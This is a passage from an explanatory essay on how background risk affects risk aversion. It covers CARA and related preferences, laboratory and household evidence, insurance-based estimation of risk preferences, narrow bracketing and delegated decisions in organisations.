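The draw with the worse toss result may have the better income, so the worse total need not combine the worse toss result with the worse income. Taking averages shows that the two risks together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. Background risk therefore never lowers the value of the toss and may raise it, whatever the background risk's mean. The inequality holds even if the two risks are not independent.

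This prediction depends on the person combining the two risks into one gamble. The staged calculation described earlier removes the effect when utility is linear, but Freeman shows that it restores the usual prediction when utility is curved. If the utility function is risk vulnerable and the person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, a background risk with a mean of zero or less makes her more risk-averse. This is because she values each stage using expected utility with distorted probabilities. The distortion lowers the mean of the background risk, and the definition of risk vulnerability already includes background risks with negative means.

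### A requirement of good sense, or a matter of taste?

Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that properness is sensible. If a person finds each of two independent lotteries undesirable and has to take one of them, she should still not want the other. They suspect that people who understood properness would insist on it in any utility function they used to guide their decisions. Another attraction is that a new insurance or futures market could increase activity in existing ones, because insuring against one risk makes a person with proper utility more willing to accept others.

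The argument does not rule out CARA. Properness requires that one bad gamble not make another attractive, but it doesn't require that one make the other worse. If a CARA decision maker would refuse each of two independent gambles, both certainty equivalents are negative, and so is their sum, which is the certainty equivalent of taking both. Weighted averages of CARA certainty equivalents satisfy properness for the same reason.

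The argument is a more serious objection to the separable preferences, which ignore mean-zero background risk but allow risk aversion to fall with expected wealth. A person with the separable preference that imitated logarithmic utility at $1,000 values an even chance of winning $570 or losing $370 at −$1.61, so she refuses it. Yet she values two independent gambles of this kind at $6.76 and accepts the pair. Together they raise her expected wealth by $200, which makes her less risk-averse, even though she would refuse either gamble alone. A person with logarithmic utility and $1,000 values one gamble at −$5.47 and the pair at −$53.90, so she refuses either offer.

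Someone attracted to the separable preferences could reply that expected wealth should determine how much risk a person takes, whatever its source. To accept this, she has to give up the independence axiom.

Even if she keeps the axiom, it doesn't determine whether she should take more or less risk in response to background risk. The person whose coefficient drops to zero at $10,000 satisfies the axiom. Her caution changes only at that threshold, yet she takes more risk when her wealth is uncertain. Substitution between risks needs a further assumption, roughly that absolute risk aversion is convex. There is some reason to expect this at high levels of wealth, because a positive, decreasing function cannot keep falling at an increasing rate forever, but no similar argument rules out a sudden drop at a particular level.

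Some people may have good reasons for caring about particular levels of wealth. Suppose the kink in the first example is at the amount someone needs for this month's rent, and each dollar short of it matters twice as much as a dollar to spare. When she has exactly enough, a $10 loss is worth avoiding. But if a $100 bet will leave her either well short or with plenty to spare, a $10 loss or gain no longer affects whether she can pay, and she can reasonably accept a small bet on favourable terms. Her response to the background risk follows from the importance she gives to the rent, so anyone who calls her choice a mistake would have to object to that importance.

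## What experiments and surveys show

An independent background risk that averages zero makes risk-vulnerable people more cautious but doesn't change the choices of people with risk-invariant preferences. Researchers have looked for this effect by adding a background risk to simple choices in experiments and by comparing households with more and less secure finances. Experiments with known, independent risks find some shift towards caution or none. Household studies find more caution, but they have less control over other differences between the people they compare.

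### Adding a risk in the laboratory

Mickael Beaud and Marc Willinger asked each of their subjects to divide money between a safe and a risky asset twice, once with a background risk and once without. In *Are People Risk Vulnerable?*, they report that 47% invested less in the risky asset when they faced the background risk, 34% invested the same amount, and 19% invested more. The paper's headline figure, that 81% of subjects are risk vulnerable, includes the 34% who made no change. If that group is instead added to those who invested more, 53% invested at least as much with the background risk as without it.

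People often answer the same question differently when asked it twice, so chance probably explains some of the changes. But chance alone should produce about as many increases as decreases, and decreases were two and a half times as common. The background risk therefore seems to have made some subjects more cautious. The 34% are harder to interpret, because anyone who put everything or nothing into the risky asset may have had no room to move further.

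Beaud and Willinger describe the background risk as actuarially neutral, meaning that it has a mean of zero. According to a later review, subjects had an even chance of losing half their endowment in one of the two rounds. This risk has a mean of zero only relative to a smaller sure endowment. Subjects who compared it with keeping the whole endowment may have been reacting partly to being poorer on average.

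Lusk and Coble (2008), in *Risk aversion in the presence of background risk*, had separate groups of subjects choose between pairs of lotteries. One group knew that a further lottery would follow, with an even chance of winning or losing $10, and another faced an even chance of losing $10 or losing nothing. Lusk and Coble call their results mixed. They found some support for greater risk aversion with either background risk, but this depended on how they modelled errors and on how they assumed subjects combined the endowment and the later lottery with their other winnings. Subjects may also have given little thought to a lottery that came after their choices.

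*Background uncertainty does not increase risk aversion in decision making* (Leder, Chapkovski and colleagues, 2024) includes the review that describes Beaud and Willinger's design, and also reports four new experiments with 863 people in total. In the first, 85 students chose repeatedly between a sure outcome and a lottery with the same mean while a wheel of fortune spun to decide whether they would keep or lose €10. Some students could see that half the wheel was green, so they knew they had a 50% chance of keeping the money. Others saw only a small part of the wheel. A control group received €5 for certain. An even chance of €10 or nothing is the same as €5 plus a fair bet of €5, so comparing the control group with the students who saw the whole wheel isolates the effect of a mean-zero risk.

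The odds of choosing the lottery were an estimated 43% lower for students who saw the whole wheel than for the control group. But each group had fewer than 30 people, and the 95% confidence interval (0.31 to 1.05 times the control group's odds) could not rule out the absence of an effect. The later experiments found no sign that a known background risk had an effect. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, with negative numbers indicating more caution.

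| Experiment | Participants, all conditions | Task | Effect of known background risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | Sure outcome or lottery | −0.20 | −0.46 to 0.05 |
| 2 | 101 | Pumping up a balloon that may burst | 0.08 | −0.38 to 0.54 |
| 4 | 492 | List of paired lotteries | −0.01 | −0.26 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 492 | Stating certainty equivalents | 0.03 | −0.23 to 0.29 |
| 4 | 492 | Picking one lottery from a list | 0.03 | −0.23 to 0.29 |

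The third experiment, with 185 people, tested only a background risk with unknown probabilities. This risk made people more cautious in one of four tasks.

Pooling all the comparisons gives an effect of −0.10, which Leder and colleagues treat as exploratory because several comparisons share a control group. They report no significant effect in their abstract but describe a small, consistent one in their conclusion. Averaging with their weights gives about −0.03 for the five comparisons in the table and about −0.15 for the nine with unknown probabilities, so the abstract is the better summary for known risks. The comparisons with unknown probabilities are also a weaker test of risk invariance, because a student who sees only part of the wheel may suspect that most of it is red and so believe the risk has a negative mean.

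None of the four experiments put participants' own money at risk, and Leder and colleagues did not check whether the background risks made participants feel more uncertain. *The effect of additional background risk on mixed risk behavior* (Mussio and de Oliveira, 2022) did find more risk-averse choices after background risk increased in an online experiment, but this before-and-after difference could also reflect practice with the task.

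### Coins of uncertain value

In a study published in 2007, Glenn Harrison, John List and Charles Towe tested whether background risk affects risk aversion among visitors to a coin collectors' fair. Visitors chose between lotteries whose prizes were money, coins with a certified grade, or ungraded coins. A coin's grade largely determines its value, so a visitor who won an ungraded coin still faced uncertainty about what it was worth. Visitors were significantly more risk-averse when the prizes were ungraded coins.

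The blog Healthcare Economist suggests another explanation. The owner of a high-quality coin would probably have paid to have it certified, so visitors may have assumed that ungraded coins were worth less. The missing grade would then have lowered the expected value of the prizes as well as adding risk.

Even if visitors expected the same value on average, a missing grade probably puts more dollars at stake on a valuable coin than on a cheap one. The added risk would then depend on which prize the visitor won. As the earlier examples of dependent risks showed, even a CARA decision maker can reverse her choice in that case.

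Herberich and List (2012), in *Digging into background risk*, tested the idea in the laboratory again, with farmers and students. Leder and colleagues report that risk aversion was lower in the lotteries with background risk than in the standard ones, but the difference was not significant.

Many of these studies use variants of a task designed by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people choose between a safer and a riskier lottery as the chance of the higher prizes rises from one row to the next. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) argues that this task cannot establish whether people are risk-averse, because the conclusion assumes a particular form of utility function. This is a serious problem for estimates of a person's risk-aversion coefficient, but less serious for a test of risk invariance, which only requires checking whether people make the same choices with and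 without the background risk. Lusk and Coble's result was still sensitive to assumptions about utility because their groups also had different endowments.

### Evidence from households

Laboratory risks are small compared with the risk of losing a job. In a 2008 article, Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella studied Italian households using a survey question about the most a person would pay for a hypothetical security with an even chance of gaining 10 million lire (about €5,000) or losing the price paid. A lower price implies more risk aversion. Under CARA, someone who would pay at most €3,000 has a coefficient of about 0.00013 per euro, compared with about 0.00068 for someone who would pay at most €1,000.

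Guiso and Paiella found that absolute risk aversion falls as a household's resources rise, by about 0.7% for each 1% increase in consumption, whereas under CARA it would stay constant. They also found higher risk aversion among people who were more likely to face uncertain income. Akbari et al. (2023) cite this work and an earlier Italian study as evidence that households invest less in risky assets when their region's economy is more volatile.

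The finding about wealth compares different people, so it does not show that anyone's risk aversion would fall if she became richer. Suppose everyone has CARA preferences, but with different coefficients. People with low coefficients take more of the risks that pay well on average, so they tend to become richer. Risk aversion would then fall with wealth across survey respondents, even though no individual's risk aversion changes.

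The finding about uncertainty has a similar weakness, because volatile regions may also be poorer or have worse prospects, and people who expect to be poorer may take fewer risks for that reason alone. Fagereng, Guiso and Pistaferri argue in *Back to Background Risk* that to measure the effect of background risk on financial choices, researchers need a measure of risk that people cannot avoid or diversify. The measure must also vary over time, so that researchers can separate its effect from fixed differences between people. To judge how important the effect is overall, they also need to know how much background risk people bear in total.

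Studies that follow people over time deal with some of these problems. In *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, Bacon, Conte and Moffatt used German survey data and found that risk aversion rose and fell with financial insecurity between 2004 and 2012, and rose particularly in 2008. Other researchers have found greater risk aversion among people who had recently experienced floods, earthquakes or a volcanic eruption. But none of these events is a mean-zero risk with known probabilities, and a financial crisis or a flood also destroys wealth, worsens expectations and frightens people.

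In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) review earlier work and cite many studies in which risk aversion measured in the laboratory failed to predict behaviour outside it. An experiment that finds no response to a small background risk is therefore weak evidence about how households respond to a large one.

### Do people count their wealth at all?

A person can respond to risks in her wealth only if she takes her wealth into account. Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025), in *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments*, tested whether people do so by linking three earlier lottery experiments in the Netherlands to survey data on the participants' finances. The experiments had about 3,400, 2,100 and 430 participants.

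They assumed that a person with wealth W who wins a prize M has utility

u(ωW + M),

where u is a power function with constant relative risk aversion. The number ω measures how much of her wealth she counts. If ω is 1, she adds the prize to everything she owns. If ω is zero, she considers the prize as if she owned nothing else.

Every estimate of ω for wealth was close to zero. In the largest experiment, participants counted less than 10 cents of every €1,000 they owned. They counted about €7 of every €1,000 of personal monthly income, and in the other two experiments they counted less than 44 cents. The results were similar whether or not participants managed their household's finances. They also agree with a 2018 study by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, which used Danish administrative records on the wealth of 442 adults.

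One exception came when the largest experiment used hypothetical prizes of €750 to €9,750 instead of €5 to €65. Participants then counted an estimated €295 of every €1,000 of personal income, but still €2 or less of every €1,000 of household income or of wealth. Larger stakes may lead people to consider more of their finances, which could help explain why Guiso and Paiella found a relationship with wealth when they asked about a €5,000 gain.

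Gu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of narrow framing. But an ω near zero also means rich and poor participants with the same u would make nearly the same choices. Wealth-invariant preferences would produce this pattern even if people considered everything they own.

CARA is an unlikely explanation because the estimated risk aversion is too large. In the largest experiment, relative risk aversion was about 0.89, which corresponds to an absolute coefficient of about 0.025 per euro for a prize of €35. A CARA decision maker with this coefficient would refuse a 50-50 bet with a possible loss of €28, however large the possible gain. More plausibly, the participants treated the lotteries separately.

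Other wealth-invariant preferences are harder to rule out. Someone who puts half her weight on a gamble's mean and half on its certainty equivalent at r = 0.05 has an average coefficient of 0.025. She is about as cautious over very small gambles as someone with a constant coefficient of 0.025. But she values an even chance of losing €28 or winning €100 at about €11, so she accepts it.

### Telling invariance from neglect

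The same ambiguity affects the experiments with background risk. A subject whose choice does not change may have ignored the background risk, or she may have considered it and found it either irrelevant or too small to matter.

Suppose a person with logarithmic utility faces a fair bet of $10, like the one in Lusk and Coble's experiment. If she has $10,000 and counts all of it, the bet raises her absolute risk aversion by about two parts in a million, which no experiment could detect. If she counts only $20 of experimental money, the bet raises it by two-thirds, from 0.05 to 0.083. An experiment with stakes this small can therefore test for risk vulnerability only if subjects ignore most of their wealth but still take account of the background risk. The results of Gu and colleagues make it plausible that subjects ignore most of their wealth. They provide little evidence about whether subjects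 take account of the background risk, since people who ignore their bank balance may still consider a risk they face in the experiment.

One way to separate invariance from neglect is to present the combined gamble explicitly. Consider the person with logarithmic utility and $1,000, and suppose for the example that she does count this money. On its own, she accepts the coin toss (win $120 or lose $100). If she also bears a fair, independent bet of $600, she should refuse it. A researcher could offer her the choice in three ways:

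- **Alone.** She takes or refuses the coin toss and bears no other risk.
- **Separately.** She bears the $600 bet whatever she does, and then takes or refuses the coin toss.
- **Combined.** She chooses between an even chance of winning or losing $600 and a lottery with four equally likely results: winning $720, winning $500, losing $480 or losing $700.

The separate and combined versions offer the same final amounts with the same probabilities. If she accepts the toss in the separate version but rejects the four-outcome lottery in the combined one, she neglected the background risk in the separate version. If she considers both risks, she refuses both. A CARA decision maker with r = 0.001 accepts all three times, because the $600 bet is irrelevant to her choice.

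The combined version is harder to understand, and some people avoid complicated lotteries whatever their attitude to risk. The researcher would need to check for this, for example by describing the coin toss alone as a lottery with four equally likely results, two that win $120 and two that lose $100.

Another design keeps the two risks separate but varies the correlation between them. Suppose the background risk is a fair bet of $1,000. As in the earlier example, the CARA decision maker with r = 0.001 accepts the coin toss if the two bets are independent or always have opposite outcomes, but refuses it if one coin settles both, so that she wins both or loses both. A subject who ignores the background risk makes the same choice in all three cases.

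If a subject's choices respond to the link but not to an independent risk, that is good evidence that her preferences are invariant. The result is less conclusive if her choices respond to neither, because she may have noticed the background risk but overlooked the link. Using both designs with the same people would help to identify these cases. The studies described above added background risks without either comparison, so the unchanged choices they found cannot be counted as evidence of risk invariance.

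### What evidence against CARA leaves open

If better data confirmed that individuals become less risk-averse as they get richer, that would reject CARA and every weighted average of CARA certainty equivalents, because all of them are wealth invariant. Under expected utility with wealth unrestricted, it would also reject risk invariance, because an increasing utility function satisfies risk invariance if and only if it satisfies wealth invariance.

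This last step requires expected utility. Under the separable preferences, risk aversion can fall as expected wealth rises while mean-zero background risk remains irrelevant. Data on wealth and small gambles could hardly distinguish these preferences from logarithmic utility, as the earlier comparison showed. Adding an independent background risk distinguishes them because it raises the risk premium only under logarithmic utility.

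An experiment could therefore vary the sure amount and the background risk separately for the same people, and make sure they consider both. If only the sure amount changed their choices, the results would count against CARA but support risk invariance. If the background risk also changed their choices, the results would count against the separable preferences as well.

Household studies can approximate this test only if they hold expected wealth constant. Guiso and Paiella find that people with less certain incomes are more risk-averse. The separable preferences predict the same pattern if those people also expect lower incomes, so the finding does not necessarily contradict risk invariance. The average size of a household's future income therefore matters as much to the test as its variability, and it is much harder to observe than current wealth.

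## Deciding when background risk can be left out of an analysis

Analysts rarely know all the risks that people bear. An insurer's records, for example, contain a customer's premium, claims and deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays), but usually not her savings, job prospects or health. If she has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), an analyst can interpret her choices without this information.

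Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, use the example of households that each have a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Under CARA, the most that a household would pay for full insurance is the amount z that solves

exp(rz) = 0.05 exp(10,000r) + 0.95.

Wealth and independent background risk cancel, as before, because each multiplies both sides by the same factor (E[exp(−rZ)] for a background risk Z). If a household would pay at most $1,000, its coefficient of absolute risk aversion r must be about 0.000137, and the analyst can predict that it would pay up to $852 for a policy with a $2,500 deductible.

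The usual alternative, constant relative risk aversion, requires the analyst to choose a figure for wealth, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Barseghyan and colleagues describe a study of contestants on the Dutch game show *Lingo* in which estimated relative risk aversion was 0.42 assuming no other wealth, 6.99 assuming 50,000 guilders and 13.08 assuming 100,000. Background risks are often just as hard to observe, which Mu and colleagues cite as a reason why risk invariance is a convenient assumption. Four questions, asked in order, help an analyst decide whether it is also safe.

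### Is the background risk independent of the choice?

Even under CARA, an analyst who overlooks a correlation between a gamble and the background risk will mistake its effect for an attitude to risk. In the earlier example of a normally distributed gamble, a correlation of 0.1 lowered the gamble's value to −$7.05, from which the analyst would infer a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0028 instead of 0.001. A correlation of −0.1 raised the value to $14.95, which is more than the gamble's mean, so the analyst would conclude that the decision maker seeks risk.

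One warning sign is that the same people appear to have different coefficients of risk aversion in different choices. Barseghyan and colleagues describe a study of 702 households that each chose deductibles for home insurance and two kinds of car insurance. A single coefficient could explain all three choices for only 23% of households, compared with 14% if the deductibles had been assigned at random. Correlated risks could produce this pattern, but so could mistaken beliefs about the chance of a claim. The analyst therefore needs direct evidence, such as whether the events that damage people's homes also threaten their jobs.

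The choice may also change the other risks. A driver with fuller insurance may take less care, which makes both a claim and an injury more likely. A high deductible may leave a household short of cash for other needs. Barseghyan and colleagues warn that a household could choose a low deductible for this reason, even if it cares little about the effect of a $1,000 bill on its lifetime wealth. The estimated coefficient would then be too high.

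### Are the tails thin enough?

The factor E[exp(−rZ)] cancels only if it is finite. For the household with r = 0.000137, this means a Laplace background risk must have a standard deviation below about $10,300. An analyst who has already cancelled the factor cannot detect a violation from the estimated coefficient. The problem appears when someone values the household's whole position, perhaps to measure its welfare. If the condition is violated, the simulated average of exp(−rZ) never converges, because occasional huge losses keep pushing it up.

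A limit on losses makes E[exp(−rZ)] finite, but its value may still depend almost entirely on very unlikely events. Suppose the household has $100,000 in shares, and its annual gain or loss on them has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of $15,000, cut off at a loss of $100,000. About 89% of E[exp(−rZ)] then comes from losses of more than $50,000, which have a probability below 0.5%. An analyst can still predict which insurance policy the household would choose, but should not trust an estimate of the household's total welfare much.

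The average coefficient in a population can be misleading in this check. In a study of Israeli car insurance that Barseghyan and colleagues review, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav estimated a mean coefficient of 0.0019 but a median of 0.0000073. In the currency units of these estimates, the upper limit on a Laplace risk's standard deviation is about 740 for a CARA decision maker with the mean coefficient and about 194,000 for one with the median.

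### Does wealth vary across the people being compared?

If risk aversion falls with wealth, an analyst who assumes CARA will mistake the effect of wealth for a difference in taste. She will also wrongly predict that a windfall leaves the demand for insurance unchanged. To check for this, she can estimate the coefficient of absolute risk aversion separately for richer and poorer households, using home values if she has no better measure of wealth.

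The Italian data in Guiso and Paiella's *Risk Aversion, Wealth and Background Risk* fail this check. But risk aversion in those data falls much more slowly as resources rise than constant relative risk aversion predicts, so replacing CARA with that standard alternative would overcorrect. Recorded wealth may also overstate the wealth that matters for a decision, because people may count only part of what they own, as Andersen, Cox and colleagues found in *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk*.

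A failed check doesn't prove that mean-zero background risk matters, because people may have the separable preferences described earlier. In that case, an analyst can leave out mean-zero risks and estimate a different coefficient for each level of expected wealth.

### Is expected utility being assumed?

If a household would pay at most $1,000 to insure against a 5% chance of losing $10,000, the reason could be CARA, or it could be linear utility with the loss weighted at 10% instead of 5%. For a policy with a $2,500 deductible, which covers $7,500 of the loss, the household would pay $852 under CARA but $750 under linear utility with the 10% weight. Background risk could also help distinguish the two explanations. By Quiggin's result, a household that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may pay less for insurance when its income is uncertain, while a CARA household would pay the same.

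Insurance data suggest that such weights are common. Barseghyan and two colleagues examined households that had each chosen three deductibles, leaving out the 13% whose choices their model could not explain. Of the rest, linear utility with distorted probabilities could account for 70% to 80%, and concave utility with undistorted probabilities for fewer than 40%. Their estimates imply that households gave a 5% chance of a claim a weight of at least 12%.

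If the coefficient needed to explain people's choices changes with the size or probability of the loss, a single CARA coefficient cannot describe their preferences, but risk invariance may still hold. For example, under a weighted average of CARA certainty equivalents, the apparent coefficient changes with the stakes, but independent background risk still does not affect choices.

Barseghyan and colleagues also point out that nearly all studies of this kind assume that people consider each choice in isolation. If people do, background risk has no effect on their choices, whatever their utility function, though it can still affect whether those choices are good for them.

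### How large the error can be

Suppose a household maximises expected utility but is not CARA. The approximate effect of a small background risk with mean zero and variance σ² follows from its derived utility, v_Z(x) = E[u(x + Z)]. The first two derivatives are approximately

v_Z' ≈ u' + ½σ²u''' and v_Z'' ≈ u'' + ½σ²u''''.

Dividing −v_Z'' by v_Z' and keeping only terms up to σ² gives the proportional change in local risk aversion:

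r_Z/r − 1 ≈ ½σ² × p × (t − r).

Here p is absolute prudence, −u'''/u'', and t is absolute temperance, −u''''/u'''. Under CARA both equal r, so the change is zero. If relative risk aversion is constant at γ and wealth is w, the change is (1 + γ)(σ/w)².

For a household with γ = 3, wealth of $100,000 and a background risk with a standard deviation of $10,000, the formula gives a 4% increase in local risk aversion. The increase is also at most 4% for any independent, mean-zero background risk whose gains and losses never exceed $10,000. The largest increase, 3.96%, comes from an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000. Adding that background risk raises the amount the household would pay to insure against the 5% chance of losing $10,000 from $581 to $585.

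An analyst who can tolerate a 10% error in the coefficient could therefore ignore background risks with a standard deviation of up to about 16% of this household's wealth. The approximation becomes less reliable for larger risks. For an even chance of winning or losing $30,000, it gives an increase of 36%, while the exact figure is 34%. Whether a risk can be ignored also depends on how much wealth the household takes into account. If it counted only $20,000, the formula would give an increase of 100% for the $10,000 risk, so the analyst could no longer leave the risk out.

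Data on people who already bear the background risk give an estimate of r_Z rather than r, so the estimate includes the effect of that risk. Predictions based on it can remain accurate for small gambles as long as the risk stays the same. They go wrong when the risk changes, for example when a government introduces unemployment insurance.

Calculating the error requires estimates not only of risk aversion but also of prudence and temperance. Schneider and Sutter suggest that neglecting the latter two may help explain why measured risk aversion often predicts behaviour poorly. Some insurance studies, including Cohen and Einav's, avoid the need for data on wealth by approximating the utility of a gain or loss Δ as Δ − ½rΔ². Because this approximation is quadratic, it sets both prudence and the error to zero. Getting similar results from CARA and from this approximation therefore does not show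 that background risk is irrelevant.

### Deciding one thing at a time

When someone makes several decisions, the outcome of each is a background risk for the others. Some people apply the same preferences to each decision separately, which Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) call narrow bracketing in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*. This can lead to dominated combinations of choices unless the preferences are wealth invariant.

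The earlier example used separable preferences, but the same thing happens under expected utility. The decision maker with logarithmic utility and $1,000 prefers a sure $4.00 to the coin toss (win $120 or lose $100). She also prefers $9,000 plus an independent toss of the same kind to a sure $9,009.39. Together, her choices give her $9,004.00 plus one toss. The two options she rejected would have given her $9,009.39 plus one toss, which is $5.39 more.

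Rabin and Weizsäcker tested for such mistakes with a pair of decisions adapted from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman:

- **First decision.** A is a sure gain of £2.40, and B is a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- **Second decision.** C is a sure loss of £7.50, and D is a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But A and D together give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C together are 10p better in both cases.

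In London, 53 participants made both decisions for real money, knowing that both would count, and 28% chose A and D. Another 45 participants chose directly among the four combined lotteries, and none picked the dominated combination of A and D. In a survey of the American public with hypothetical amounts in hundreds of dollars, 66% chose A and D when the decisions were separate, and 6% did when choosing among the combined lotteries.

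For another pair of problems in the survey, 29% of respondents chose the dominated combination even when they saw the combined lotteries. Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain this, so narrow bracketing may not account for every mistake. Using a statistical model that assumes everyone has the same utility function, they estimate that about 89% of people bracket narrowly. The model also implies that a typical narrow bracketer would give up about $183 in some pair of decisions with payoffs between −$1,550 and $2,500.

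CARA decision makers avoid these losses because they make the same choices whether or not they consider everything together. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) notes that researchers therefore cannot distinguish narrow from broad bracketing when someone's choices over risky wealth are CARA.

### Delegating decisions in an organisation

Organisations often have to let different people make different decisions. Mu and colleagues give the example of a bank where a trader chooses between contracts on the price of hogs and an administrator chooses insurance for the building. The two sets of risks are independent.

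Suppose the building has a 10% chance of suffering $100,000 of damage, and the administrator has CARA preferences with r = 0.00003. She would pay up to $35,589 for full insurance, so she accepts a policy costing $35,000. The trader has CARA preferences with r = 0.00001. He is offered a contract that pays $16,000 for taking on a 10% chance of losing $100,000. He would bear that risk for as little as $15,857, so he accepts.

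The bank has paid $35,000 to get rid of one risk and received $16,000 for taking on another just like it. If both employees had made the opposite choice, the bank would face the same risk and have $19,000 more. Both employees have CARA preferences, but the bank still loses money because they price the same risk differently.

By the earlier theorem about combined choices, the bank can rule out such losses only if the same monotone additive statistic represents both employees' preferences. It is easy to show that a common statistic is enough. Let C be the common statistic, and suppose that the trader prefers X to X′ and the administrator prefers Y to Y′. Then

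C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y) > C(X′) + C(Y′) = C(X′ + Y′).

If X′ + Y′ dominated X + Y, C would have to give it at least as high a value, so it cannot dominate.

Conversely, one can exploit any failure of additivity as the insurer and the hog market exploited the bank, even if both employees have the same wealth-invariant preferences. Suppose that both are disappointment-averse in the way described earlier, so that the coin toss is worth −$26.67 on its own and $10 alongside an independent bet to win or lose $1,000. The trader, who has the $1,000 bet either way, adds the coin toss rather than a sure $9. The administrator pays $26 to avoid another toss. If both had made the opposite choice, the bank would have had the same risks and $35 more.

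The separable preferences also fail the test unless v is affine. Suppose that both employees rank gambles by

max(E[X], 0) + C_r(X), with r = 0.00001.

The administrator considers only the building, where every option has a negative mean, so the first term is zero. She would pay up to $15,857 to insure it, and she buys the insurance for $15,800. The trader can choose between a sure profit of $100,000 and a contract that pays $113,000 with a 10% chance of losing $100,000 of it. He takes the contract because it scores 200,143 and the sure profit scores 200,000. The bank ends up with $97,200 and a 10% chance of losing $100,000. If both had chosen the opposite, it would have had $100,000 and the same risk.

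The administrator went wrong by leaving out the trader's expected profit, not the uncertainty around it. If she had known he expected to make $103,000, she would have been willing to pay at most $12,928 for insurance, so she would have refused the policy.

If an organisation cannot get everyone to use the same additive rule, it can make some decisions together. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study people who divide their income sources into groups and evaluate the risks within each group jointly. They find that larger groups make it easier to avoid dominated outcomes.
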